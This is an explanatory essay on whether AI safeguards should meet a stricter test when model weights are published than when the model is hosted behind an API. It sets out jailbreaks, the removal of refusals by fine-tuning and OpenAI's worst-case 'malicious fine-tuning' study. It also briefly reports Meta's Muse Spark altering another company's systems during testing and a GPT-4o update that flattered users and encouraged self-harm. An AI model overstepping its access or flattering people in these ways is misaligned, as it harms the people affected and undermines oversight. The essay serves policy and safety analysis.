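# Should Safeguard Adequacy Be Judged Differently for API Access and Downloadable Weights?

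## Release modes, safeguards and what "adequate" means

A company that has trained an AI model must decide how other people can use it. It may run the model on its own computers and let customers send requests over the internet, or it may publish the model as files that anyone can download, run and alter. There are several options in between, and a developer can move from one to another over time. The choice affects safety because the most capable models can help people do serious harm, above all through chemical weapons, biological weapons and cyberattacks. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are measures meant to keep people from misusing the model in these ways. Many safeguards work only while the developer controls the model, so those that are adequate for one kind of release may not be adequate for another.

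### The range of release modes

A developer can publish a model's weights or keep them back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines weights as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. In practice they are a very large file of numbers, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model without asking anyone. Most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and training code, so publishing the weights does not make a model open source in the usual sense.

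Most people use an AI model only as part of a larger system. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes the model (the trained network with its weights) from the system (the model plus an interface, safety filters and a setting for its use). One model can be part of many systems that carry different risks. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the US developer Anthropic, announced two systems built on the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

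Five release modes cover most of what developers do.

| Release mode | Who sees the model in use | Who can change the model | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted partners only | The developer, who also knows each partner | The developer | The developer |
| Public hosted access (website, app or API) | The developer or the partner running the service | The developer | The developer, for one account or for everyone |
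| Hosted fine-tuning | The developer or the partner running the service | The developer, and customers within limits the developer sets | The developer |
| Weights under gated access | Whoever runs each copy | Every approved holder | The developer can stop new downloads, but existing copies remain |
| Fully open weights | Whoever runs each copy | Anyone | Nobody, once copies have spread |

Mythos 5 and GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life-sciences model, both belong in the first row. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026) describes a programme that sponsors access to GPT-Rosalind for vetted outside developers. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, proposes a more general scheme, with risk levels for each tool, criteria for legitimate users and ways of verifying them.

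A developer can fully withdraw a model that it offers through public hosted access, though it may know little about who its users are. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 three days after launching it. On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls that required the company to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and one other model for all users. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

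Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a small set of examples. When a developer sells this as a service, customers can change the model's behaviour without holding the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that such services can override safety guardrails even in hosted models. Hosting a model therefore does not guarantee that it still behaves as its developer trained it to.

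On Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models, "gated" means only that a model's authors require users to request access before downloading it. Approval may be automatic, as JFrog's *ARTIFACTORY* guide notes, or the authors may review requests by hand. Only manual review can keep anyone out, since automatic approval just collects names. In either case, approved users get the same files they would get from an open release.

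Anyone can download fully open weights, but not everyone can run them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running DeepSeek v3, a large Chinese open-weight model, on one's own hardware requires eight specialised chips costing about $256,000 in total, excluding servers. Renting computing power is often easier, and smaller models derived from DeepSeek's work run on a personal computer. The cost keeps some people out and leads many others to use open-weight models through a company's hosted service, which may add its own filters. An attacker who can pay to buy or rent the hardware can bypass that service and any filters it adds.

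The last row of the table differs most from the others in whether a model can be withdrawn. Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual malicious users, but a motivated person can still find a copy that someone has stored or reposted. Tse and colleagues describe open release as one-way, because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. This is one reason for a staged release, in which the developer widens access step by step, as Z.AI did in 2026 with its GLM-5.3 model.

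### Refusal, blocking and monitoring

Model-level safeguards are built into the weights during training. The most common is refusal, the model's trained habit of declining harmful requests. Another is a lack of dangerous knowledge, which a developer can achieve by removing the relevant material from the training data. System-level safeguards, such as banning a user's account, sit outside the weights, in the software and procedures around the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, uses the term "system safeguards" differently. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* applies the term to anything that stops a person who already has access from getting harmful behaviour out of a system, so it includes refusal.

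*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hosted assistant with a full set of protections. Users must pass an identity check to open an account. If a user sends a harmful request, a blocking classifier, a separate AI system, reads it first and rejects it if it looks harmful. If the request gets through, the model may still refuse it. If the model answers, another classifier reads the question and answer together and can block the answer before the user sees it. Both classifiers log what they block. Accounts that keep sending suspicious requests are temporarily suspended, then warned, then banned, and in very serious cases a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities.

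A model's tendency to refuse is part of its weights and is copied with them, while a classifier that blocks requests is a separate program that someone has to keep running. Refusals and blocks look much the same to the user, and people often call both "refusals". The difference is visible in Fable 5. When its classifiers flag a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, even though the main model might have answered.

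Monitoring means recording and reviewing use, usually after the user already has the answer, so that the operator can act against the account. It cannot take back the first harmful answer, but it can prevent later ones and detect patterns that no single request would reveal. Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention of all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 partly to catch attacks that are spread across many requests.

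Attackers can get around these protections in two broad ways, jailbreaking and tampering. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that bypasses its safeguards without changing the weights. Anyone can attempt one, even on a hosted service. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, which works across most harmful requests. Tampering changes the weights or the model's internal workings, for instance by training the model on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. It normally requires either the weights or a fine-tuning service that lets customers change them remotely.

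### Adequate against whom, and to what level

Whether a safeguard is adequate depends on who attacks it and with what means, how much harm the unprotected model could help them do, and how much expected harm society or the developer will tolerate.

In Clymer and colleagues' example, the attacker is a novice, defined as a single person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Without safeguards, the model could give that person meaningful help. The safeguards are adequate if the expected large-scale harm stays below a threshold *T*, which a developer might state in deaths per year or in financial damage. Their method does not supply the threshold, which is a matter of policy.

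Their way of getting from a safeguard test to an estimate of harm runs through time. A red team, which is a group paid to attack the system, records how long it takes to get harmful requests answered. Suppose that *w*(*t*) is the share of attackers willing to spend *t* hours on an attempt, that *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after *t* hours with an unprotected model, and that getting round the safeguards uses up *s* hours. In simplified form, the chance that an attempt succeeds is then

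*P* = Σ *w*(*t*) · *p*(*t* − *s*)

with *p* equal to zero when *t* is smaller than *s*. To take an invented case, an attacker willing to spend 300 hours who loses 200 of them to the safeguards has the same chance as someone with 100 hours and no safeguards to beat. Multiplying *P* by the number of attempts and the harm from each success gives the expected harm. Clymer and colleagues then subtract the harm they would expect if the developer had never deployed the assistant. The attraction of the method is that it turns a vague question about whether safeguards are "robust" into one about hours, although the estimates of *w* and *p* rest heavily on expert judgement.

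A threat model describes the attacker and the route to harm. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) divides the description of the attacker into six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. Few developers are this specific. Zhang read the safety policies that twelve companies had published by April 2026. Magic, a small US developer, described a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Amazon's policy mentions "a non-subject matter expert" for weapons of mass destruction, and the policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker in either of the two domains Zhang examined. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek had mostly not published this kind of information, although nobody can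 withdraw their models after release.

An attack budget is the time, money, skill and computing that an attacker, or a tester standing in for one, may use to defeat a safeguard. A test result can be almost meaningless without it. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart and found a universal attack on the biological safeguards of each, but the second took about 40 times as much expert effort. Reporting only that testers defeated both sets of safeguards would hide that difference. For a model whose weights are public, the budget must also cover tampering. Tse and colleagues distinguish four levels of attacker here: ordinary users with ready-made bypass tools, skilled developers with a single machine and public fine-tuning software, professional engineering teams, and actors whose resources rival the developer's.

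Whether a model needs safeguards depends on its capabilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, allows for two kinds of safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. The first shows that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm. The second applies when the model has that ability, and relies on stress tests of the safeguards. Companies mark the switch from the first to the second with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which their policies call for stronger protection. A threshold such as "meaningful help to a novice" assumes a particular kind of attacker, so the same model may fall on the other side of the threshold if the attacker is different.

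### Two kinds of dangerous help

Chemical and biological weapons call for different safeguards than cyberattacks do. The traditional worry about these weapons is that few people know how to make them, and a model could pass that knowledge to others. Zhang cites a March 2026 trial in which novices with access to leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with ordinary internet search. But producing a weapon also takes materials and laboratory work, and others besides the developer can add barriers there, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. When the dangerous knowledge is a fairly small body, a developer can try to withhold it without making the model less useful for everyone else. For a long time Anthropic blocked only a narrow selection of questions related to biological weapons.

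Cyberattacks depend more on a skill that defenders also need. A maintainer and an attacker may send the same request to find security flaws in a piece of code. Anthropic sorts such requests into benign, ambiguous and harmful, and its public classifiers block both the ambiguous and the harmful ones, which it admits hinders legitimate users. Because intent is so hard to judge from the request, the requester's identity matters more, which is the reasoning behind giving Mythos 5 to vetted defenders.

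The contrast between biological and cyber help is getting weaker as models improve at science, because some biological skills now also seem to have both beneficial and harmful uses. Anthropic found that its newest models could predict how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, which is useful for gene therapy and potentially for designing dangerous viruses. Anthropic was no longer certain that narrow blocking was enough, so it launched Fable 5 with most biology and chemistry requests diverted to the older model.

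### The question and three answers to it

Suppose a developer has shown that its safeguards are adequate for a model behind an API and now wants to publish the weights. Should it have to pass the same test? One view is that every release should meet the same limit on residual risk, the expected harm that remains with all safeguards in force. Another is that downloadable weights should face a stricter test than hosted access. A third is that the test should be based on marginal risk, the harm the release would add beyond what people can already cause with existing models and tools.

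## The case for one limit on risk, whatever the release mode

Suppose two people carry out the same attack with the help of an AI model, one by jailbreaking a hosted model and the other by downloading a model and removing its safeguards. Their victims suffer the same harm. If society limits the expected deaths per year it will accept from the hosted model, it has no obvious reason to set a higher or lower limit for the downloadable one. This is the basic argument for a single limit on residual risk. The evidence a developer has to provide still depends on the release mode, since a jailbreak test reveals little about a model whose weights anyone can change, but that evidence has to rule out the same amount of risk in both cases.

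MacCarthy (2026) states the view most directly in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that developers should have to reduce a model's risks to acceptable levels, and that publishing the weights is a separate business decision that does not change this duty. Tse and colleagues take a similar position on outcomes. They adopt the "red lines", or unacceptable outcomes, of a companion framework for frontier models in general, and argue that an open-weight model reaches them at a lower capability level. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in July 2026 for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. This is a weaker claim, because the same test can still have different pass marks for open and closed models.

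### Fairness between developers

A common limit also prevents developers from gaining an advantage by choosing the release mode with the easiest test. MacCarthy's example is Meta, which began offering its Muse Spark 1.1 model through an API in July 2026. During cybersecurity testing, the model had reached the internet through an outside tester's misconfiguration and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and the US government's voluntary review programme apparently excluded open-weight models. MacCarthy finds it absurd that the newer model could skip the review because Meta intended to give it away. In this incident a model exceeded its bounds, rather than a person misusing it, but developers have the same incentive to avoid review in both cases.

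The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends the exclusion. It argues that open and closed models have different lifecycles and security properties, so sending both through one checkpoint would produce paperwork without equal protection. This is a good argument against identical procedures, but not against a common limit on risk, which lets procedures differ.

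Outsiders also need a common standard to compare developers' claims. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models before publishing their weights in 2025 and judged them not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Outsiders could not check whether the two companies had privately reached the same judgement about their own models.

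Atkinson (2025) makes a parallel legal argument in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*. Atkinson, a former in-house lawyer at the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes open models, holds that copyright infringement, privacy violations and breaches of contract do not become permissible because a developer shares the result. Atkinson would make one exception, a narrow safe harbour for genuine non-commercial research. The argument applies only partly to misuse by strangers, because developers themselves commit many of these violations while building a model.

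### Access has more than two settings

Solaiman and colleagues object to treating "open" and "closed" as fixed amounts of access. Releasing a model makes it available, but people also need the means to use it. The paper groups these means into resourcing (computing power and money), technical usability (interfaces, tools and the skill required) and utility (how well the model serves a particular user, such as in their own language). Most novices may be unable to run an open-weight model that needs a rack of specialised chips, while anyone who can type can use a hosted model through a chat window.

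They compared four leading models of early 2025: the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek v3, and the closed-weight GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All four had chat interfaces and APIs, users could fine-tune them, and they were about equally useful apart from differences such as image input. The clearer difference was that anyone running the open-weight models on their own had to pay for hardware.

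Solaiman and colleagues' analysis lends some support to a common limit on risk, though they do not propose one. If access varies in several ways at once, the label on a release is a poor guide to its danger, and separate limits for "open" and "hosted" releases will not suit the cases in between. A hosted service with weak filters, anonymous accounts and unrestricted fine-tuning may be almost as permissive as a download. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes that the degree of openness should be based on a risk assessment.

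The comparison does understate a difference in monitoring. Customers could fine-tune all four models, but OpenAI can inspect the training examples they upload, while Meta cannot see how people fine-tune its models on their own computers. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that developers cannot monitor models run locally.

### What a common limit implies

A simple formula, devised here as an illustration and not taken from the literature, shows how these differences affect residual risk:

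*R* = *N* × *b* × (1 − *d*) × *g* × *h*

It is a relative of the calculation by Clymer and colleagues, with the time an attacker spends left out. Suppose that *N* people attempt a certain kind of attack each year and that every success causes harm *h*. An attempt succeeds with probability *p*₀ without the model and *p*₁ with its unrestricted help. To get that help, the attacker has to bypass the safeguards within the attack budget, which happens with probability *b*. The operator may then notice and stop the attacker before any harm occurs, with probability *d*. Attackers who fail at either point fall back on *p*₀. The overall chance that an attempt succeeds is therefore

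*b*(1 − *d*)*p*₁ + [1 − *b*(1 − *d*)]*p*₀ = *p*₀ + *b*(1 − *d*)(*p*₁ − *p*₀)

The *p*₀ on the right is the risk that would exist anyway. The formula comes from subtracting *p*₀, writing *g* for the gain *p*₁ − *p*₀, and multiplying by *N* and *h*. The value of *g* depends on the baseline, which might be a world without AI or one with today's other models. The third view is about which baseline to use. Police work and DNA order screening hinder attackers however they got their help, so these measures affect both *p*₀ and *p*₁ and do not count towards *d*.

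Now let *T* be the highest residual risk that society will tolerate. A release passes if *R* is no greater than *T*, which is the same as requiring that

*g* ≤ *T* / [*N* × *h* × *b* × (1 − *d*)]

Good safeguards on a hosted model make *b* small, and good monitoring makes *d* large. The right-hand side is then large, so the model can pass even if it would be quite dangerous without protection. With open weights, *d* is close to zero. As Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out, there is generally no central point from which anyone can monitor or moderate such models. Unless the model resists tampering, *b* is close to one, because users can switch off any external filter and remove trained refusals by fine-tuning. The condition becomes

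*g* ≤ *T* / (*N* × *h*)

The developer has to show that the model would add very little to an attacker's chance of success once its safeguards are gone. It can't show this with a safety case that relies on safeguards, such as Clymer and colleagues', so an open-weight developer without tamper resistance has to argue mainly that the model lacks the ability to help an attacker much.

Novices cannot fine-tune a large model themselves, but *b* should not stay low for them, because they can use a model that someone else has altered. Tse and colleagues observe that a professional team can do the difficult work once and republish the result for ordinary users to download. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The attack budget that matters for tampering is therefore that of the most capable person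 willing to share the altered model.

A developer can lower either *b* or *g*. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so tamper resistance can at best make the job expensive. That would still lower *b* if the cost exceeded what likely attackers could pay. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data lowers *g* because it leaves less for an attacker to unlock. Whatever the method, the developer needs to measure *g* after tampering, because attackers can add skills to a model as well as remove its refusals. For this reason, Tse and colleagues want assessments to cover the most that a well-resourced actor could extract from the weights. They also cite evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between a model with safeguards and one stripped of them widens as models get larger.

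This answers a common objection to reviewing open-weight models, that a reviewer tests the version with guardrails while bad actors use one without them. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or by training another model on their outputs, and that the possibility of removal is no reason to leave safeguards out. A stronger reply is that the reviewer should test the stripped version. MacCarthy mentions a researcher at the non-profit CivAI who asked a model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. That shows *b* was effectively one for that model, but *g* is still unknown, because the answer may have been wrong, incomplete or easy to find elsewhere.

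### Whether anyone can estimate the terms

Testers can measure *b* by attacking the safeguards, and they can estimate part of *g* with trials that compare people who have the model with people who do not. *N* and *h* are much closer to guesswork. Clymer and colleagues call their version a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". Errors in the factors also multiply, so if all five are too high by a factor of three, *R* is too high by a factor of 243.

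The terms are also not independent. A skilled attacker is more likely than a novice to get past the safeguards and avoid detection, but may gain less from the model. A careful assessor would calculate *R* separately for each group of attackers and add up the results, which requires still more estimates. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models sophisticated and opportunistic attackers separately and compares four release policies, ranging from controlled access to minimally restricted open weights. Across thousands of combinations of its thirteen inputs, each policy came out best in some cases. How often each one did so depended strongly on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so a formula may not settle the matter.

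Comparing two releases of the same model is easier. If the same people would attempt misuse either way, and tampering only removes safeguards, *N*, *g* and *h* cancel out. The open release is then riskier than the hosted one by a factor of 1 / [*b*(1 − *d*)], where *b* and *d* are the hosted release's values. But a limit on risk is meant to determine whether a release is acceptable, and this ratio cannot show that.

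Rare catastrophes are the hardest part of applying one limit. An attack that has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year and would kill a million people adds 100 expected deaths a year, the same as 100 attacks a year that each kill one person. Testers cannot directly observe an event that rare. Commey has to take the cost of catastrophe as an input, and a small change in such an assumption can decide whether a model passes. A limit on each release also does not cap the total risk. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can add up over successive releases that each look acceptable.

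One way to reduce the guesswork is to limit what the unprotected model can do, whatever the release mode. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that some thresholds ignore guardrails. In the formula, this means setting *b* to one and *d* to zero for hosted models too. Such a rule is simpler to check, but it gives developers no credit for safeguards that work, and it would block some hosted models that are safe in practice. Tse and colleagues prefer an overall judgement to a calculation. They weigh the exposure a release creates against society's ability to absorb the harm, so whether a model of a given capability passes could depend on how well prepared the society is.

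### Equal in form, unequal in effect

A common limit will sometimes allow a developer to host a model but forbid it to publish the weights. A hosted model and a published one could still be close in capability. According to Zhang, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge relevant to weapons. If that test were a good measure of *g*, the two models would be almost equally dangerous without safeguards, but only the closed one stayed behind OpenAI's own protections.

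Supporters of open models may see this as an indirect ban. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* opposes untested reforms that disproportionately burden open development, and argues for permitting powerful open models unless they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. OpenAI warns against letting frontier safety policy turn into "open-weights policy by another name", and wants obligations to be proportionate to capabilities and risks.

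Supporters of a single limit reply that a standard can produce unequal results without being biased. An emissions limit can be the same for every car even though cars without a catalytic converter seldom meet it. Likewise, the risk limit applies whether or not the weights are released, and an open-weight developer can pass with a model that has little dangerous ability or that resists tampering well enough. Amodei takes this position, arguing that testing should establish whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk. His company, Anthropic, sells hosted access and might benefit if open models failed, but he denies wanting protection from competition, and the argument does not depend on who makes it.

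Hosted models can fail the same test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, found that attackers given ten attempts could still get past the safeguards of major models about half the time. More recently, testers at the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks that got past the safeguards of the hosted models Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) and Grok 4.5 (xAI), according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If a jailbreak takes little effort and nobody monitors the accounts, a hosted model carries nearly the same risk as a downloadable one until its developer fixes the problem.

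This deals with the charge of bias, but the formula includes only harm. Open weights let people keep sensitive data on their own machines and let researchers and cyberdefenders study and adapt a model without asking its developer. If society tolerates risk partly in exchange for benefits, it could reasonably tolerate more risk from a release that brings more benefits. A defender of the common limit can reply that the people an attack kills may never have shared in those benefits. This reply is more persuasive for mass-casualty weapons than for minor fraud, so a single limit is easiest to defend for the most serious harms.

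Even there, most open-weight developers do not yet produce the evidence needed to pass. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four evaluation approaches the paper proposes for open weights, and most met none. A developer that has not measured what its model can do after tampering cannot show that *R* is below *T*. A common limit, strictly applied, would therefore block many open releases for lack of evidence, whether or not the models were dangerous.

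## The case for a stricter test for downloadable weights

Risk estimates may be wrong, and a developer can correct a mistake about a hosted model much more easily than one about a model whose weights it has published. People who favour a stricter test for downloadable weights argue that they therefore need a wider margin of safety. A single limit doesn't provide that margin, because it treats two releases alike when their estimated risks are equal.

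Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open-weight models it published that August. People have downloaded that model from Hugging Face more than three million times in a month.

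A developer that hosts its model can also update or restrict it without withdrawing it, as Hadley (2026) notes in *Guardrails Under Test*. An open-weight developer that learns of a flaw can publish a corrected version, but Tse and colleagues point out that this helps only if the people running the model choose to adopt it, and an attacker has no reason to. Licence terms are a weak substitute. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which their licence explicitly prohibited.

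### How harm adds up

The harm from a flaw in a model's safeguards depends on how long attackers can exploit it. If the flaw causes expected harm *m* per day and a hosted developer fixes it after *F* days, the total expected harm is *m* × *F*. For downloadable weights it is *m* × *L*, where *L* is the number of days the model remains useful to attackers. If, hypothetically, the fix takes one week and the model remains useful to attackers for two years, the flaw causes about 104 times as much harm when the weights are downloadable.

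That comparison overstates the advantage of hosted access, because attackers keep finding new flaws. If they find ten jailbreaks a year and each works for a week, the hosted model is exposed for 140 of the 730 days, and the ratio falls to about five. If nobody monitors the service or fixes flaws, the ratio falls to one. The time argument therefore depends on how well the developer monitors the hosted model and fixes its flaws.

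The daily harm *m* can also rise after release, as attackers learn better ways to use a model and cheaper hardware lets more of them run it. Willison (2026) quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who believes that an open-weight model from 2025 could hack into most networks if someone built the right penetration-testing software around it. This is an expert's opinion and not a test result, but it shows why an assessment made at release may soon be out of date. If *m* doubled every year, two years of exposure would do as much harm as 4.3 years at the original rate. A hosted developer would face the same improvements in attack methods, but it could strengthen its safeguards or retire the model.

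A similar worry applies to biology. The essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* predicts that the risk from a published model will grow as scientists design more dangerous viruses and knowledge of them spreads. It also gives reasons why *m* might fall, such as better screening of DNA orders. Attackers may also move on to newer models, so the old one would have little effect of its own. The argument is strongest for a model that is well ahead of the alternatives, in a field where defences improve slowly.

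One weakness of a yearly risk limit is that a model with downloadable weights might meet it in the first year and exceed it in the third, when nobody can withdraw the weights. The developer would have to show that the model will stay below the limit until it is obsolete, which requires forecasting what tools other people will build.

### The value of waiting

When a decision cannot be reversed, waiting for more information can be worthwhile even if acting now looks beneficial. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open "option value".

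Suppose that publishing a model's weights would bring one unit of benefit a month for two years, beyond what hosted access brings. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it would also do 100 units of harm. Publishing now has an expected value of 24 − 10 = 14 units, so it is better than never publishing. The developer could instead host the model for six months while running more tests. If those tests reliably reveal whether the model is dangerous, the developer will publish it in the 90% of cases in which it is safe and collect the remaining 18 months of benefit. Waiting then has a higher expected value, 0.9 × 18 = 16.2 units, even though it gives up a quarter of the possible benefit.

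Waiting is worthwhile here only because the developer learns from the tests. If they would catch a dangerous model less than about 73% of the time, publishing immediately would be better. With a hosted release, the developer has much less reason to delay, because it can withdraw the model if later tests go badly.

### What a stricter test requires

Tse and colleagues give open weights a wider margin of safety by lowering the level of dangerous capability that triggers extra precautions. The earlier formula can show what the margin adds. Under a common limit, open weights without tamper resistance pass if *g*, the gain they give an attacker, is no greater than *T* / (*N* × *h*). A stricter test divides the right-hand side by a safety factor *k*, which is greater than one:

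*g* ≤ *T* / (*k* × *N* × *h*)

If *k* is three, the model has to look three times safer than the common limit requires. Tse and colleagues note that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models, so *k* has no accepted value.

The test also measures *g* against a skilled adversary. The usual rule is to assess the model as if it had no refusals, after the adversary has trained it further. AISI recommends giving auditors full access to the model so they can estimate this worst case. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of biological risks, likewise lists performance after adversarial fine-tuning among the things to test before release.

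Removing refusals is the easier part of such a test. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from Far.ai, removed them from Meta's Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The larger models answered more questions about hazardous chemistry correctly, and they kept that knowledge without their safeguards. Training a model to be better at dangerous tasks takes more money and expertise, and few developers have tried it.

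### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI provided the first full example of this stricter test before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that earlier open-weight developers had mainly reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. They instead used OpenAI's best training methods to make its model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity, which they called "malicious fine-tuning".

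The imagined attacker had technical expertise, could collect specialist data and could spend more than a million dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. In biology, the team trained gpt-oss-120b on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. In cybersecurity, the team used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, practice exercises in breaking into computer systems. Further training also brought the refusal rate close to zero without reducing the model's general abilities.

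The usual tests can be misleading. The released version scored zero on long written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After malicious fine-tuning, it scored above 20%, OpenAI's approximate baseline for human experts.

The team compared the altered model with o3, which was then one of OpenAI's leading hosted models, and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For biology, the team used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get from the hosted model through jailbreaks.

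| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten practical knowledge in biology | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written questions on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
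| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory protocols | Worse | Better than all three |
| Four outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |

The altered model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity, because the original model had never refused these tasks and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. In a harder test that simulated attacks on whole networks, every model scored zero without hints.

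OpenAI's policy labels a model "High" if it could, among other things, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company had judged o3 to be below that level. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b was also below it, even after the extra training. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might slightly increase the biological abilities of open-weight models but would not advance them significantly, and OpenAI published the weights.

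The study probably underestimated the competing open-weight models because the team did not fine-tune them, and so overestimated how much gpt-oss added. But its training data were limited and its supporting software was simple, so a better-prepared attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss. The possible underestimate of gpt-oss matters more for a stricter test, which is supposed to find the most an attacker could achieve.

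OpenAI also designed the test, ran it and decided what the results meant. Three researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, complained in Transformer that the company had relied on internal frameworks without outside oversight. They called its standard "a moving target", because OpenAI judged gpt-oss partly against whatever other models existed at the time.

### What has changed since

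Developers of leading open-weight models can no longer assume that such a test will end as OpenAI's did. In July 2025, OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product, as High in biology. A year later, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 was nearing leading US models in performance, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open-weight models might reach the High level if progress continued. They added that safe releases would then probably need new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks.

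Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports a study that fine-tuned the company's Inkling models to bring out their worst-case capabilities, but most of the model families that Paskov and colleagues reviewed had no comparable evaluation. Cost may be part of the reason. A company that can afford to train a leading model can probably afford a million-dollar attack on it, but a university or start-up that adapts an existing model may not. A rule could therefore require the full study only for models near the frontier, the same limit Tse and colleagues set for their framework.

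### Opening models in tiers

The Centre for Future Generations wants developers to provide more evidence of safety before they publish more capable models. Its report *Beyond the Binary* recommends that government AI safety institutes set risk thresholds and testing methods, because formal international standards take too long to develop. Developers could then use an approach developed by AISI to present a safety case for an open release. The Centre also wants the European Union's AI Office to help develop rules for open weights, to avoid a situation where hosted models face rigorous scrutiny and equally capable open ones face almost none.

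In their Transformer article, the same researchers add that some future weights might be available only to verified users for approved purposes, as some medical databases are. They acknowledge that this would need careful new design. One difficulty is that a database can log each query, but an approved user of a model's weights has a complete copy. A single leak would make the restricted release an open one, so the decision to release the weights would still need to allow for that.

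Amodei accepts much of this reasoning but does not ask for a separate standard. In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, he calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and says the company has never advocated banning open weights. He thinks open weights may carry a higher risk, but he would leave that question to the tests he wants for all capable models. He is particularly worried about biology, where an attacker might quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus while the defence would take years. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and audits.

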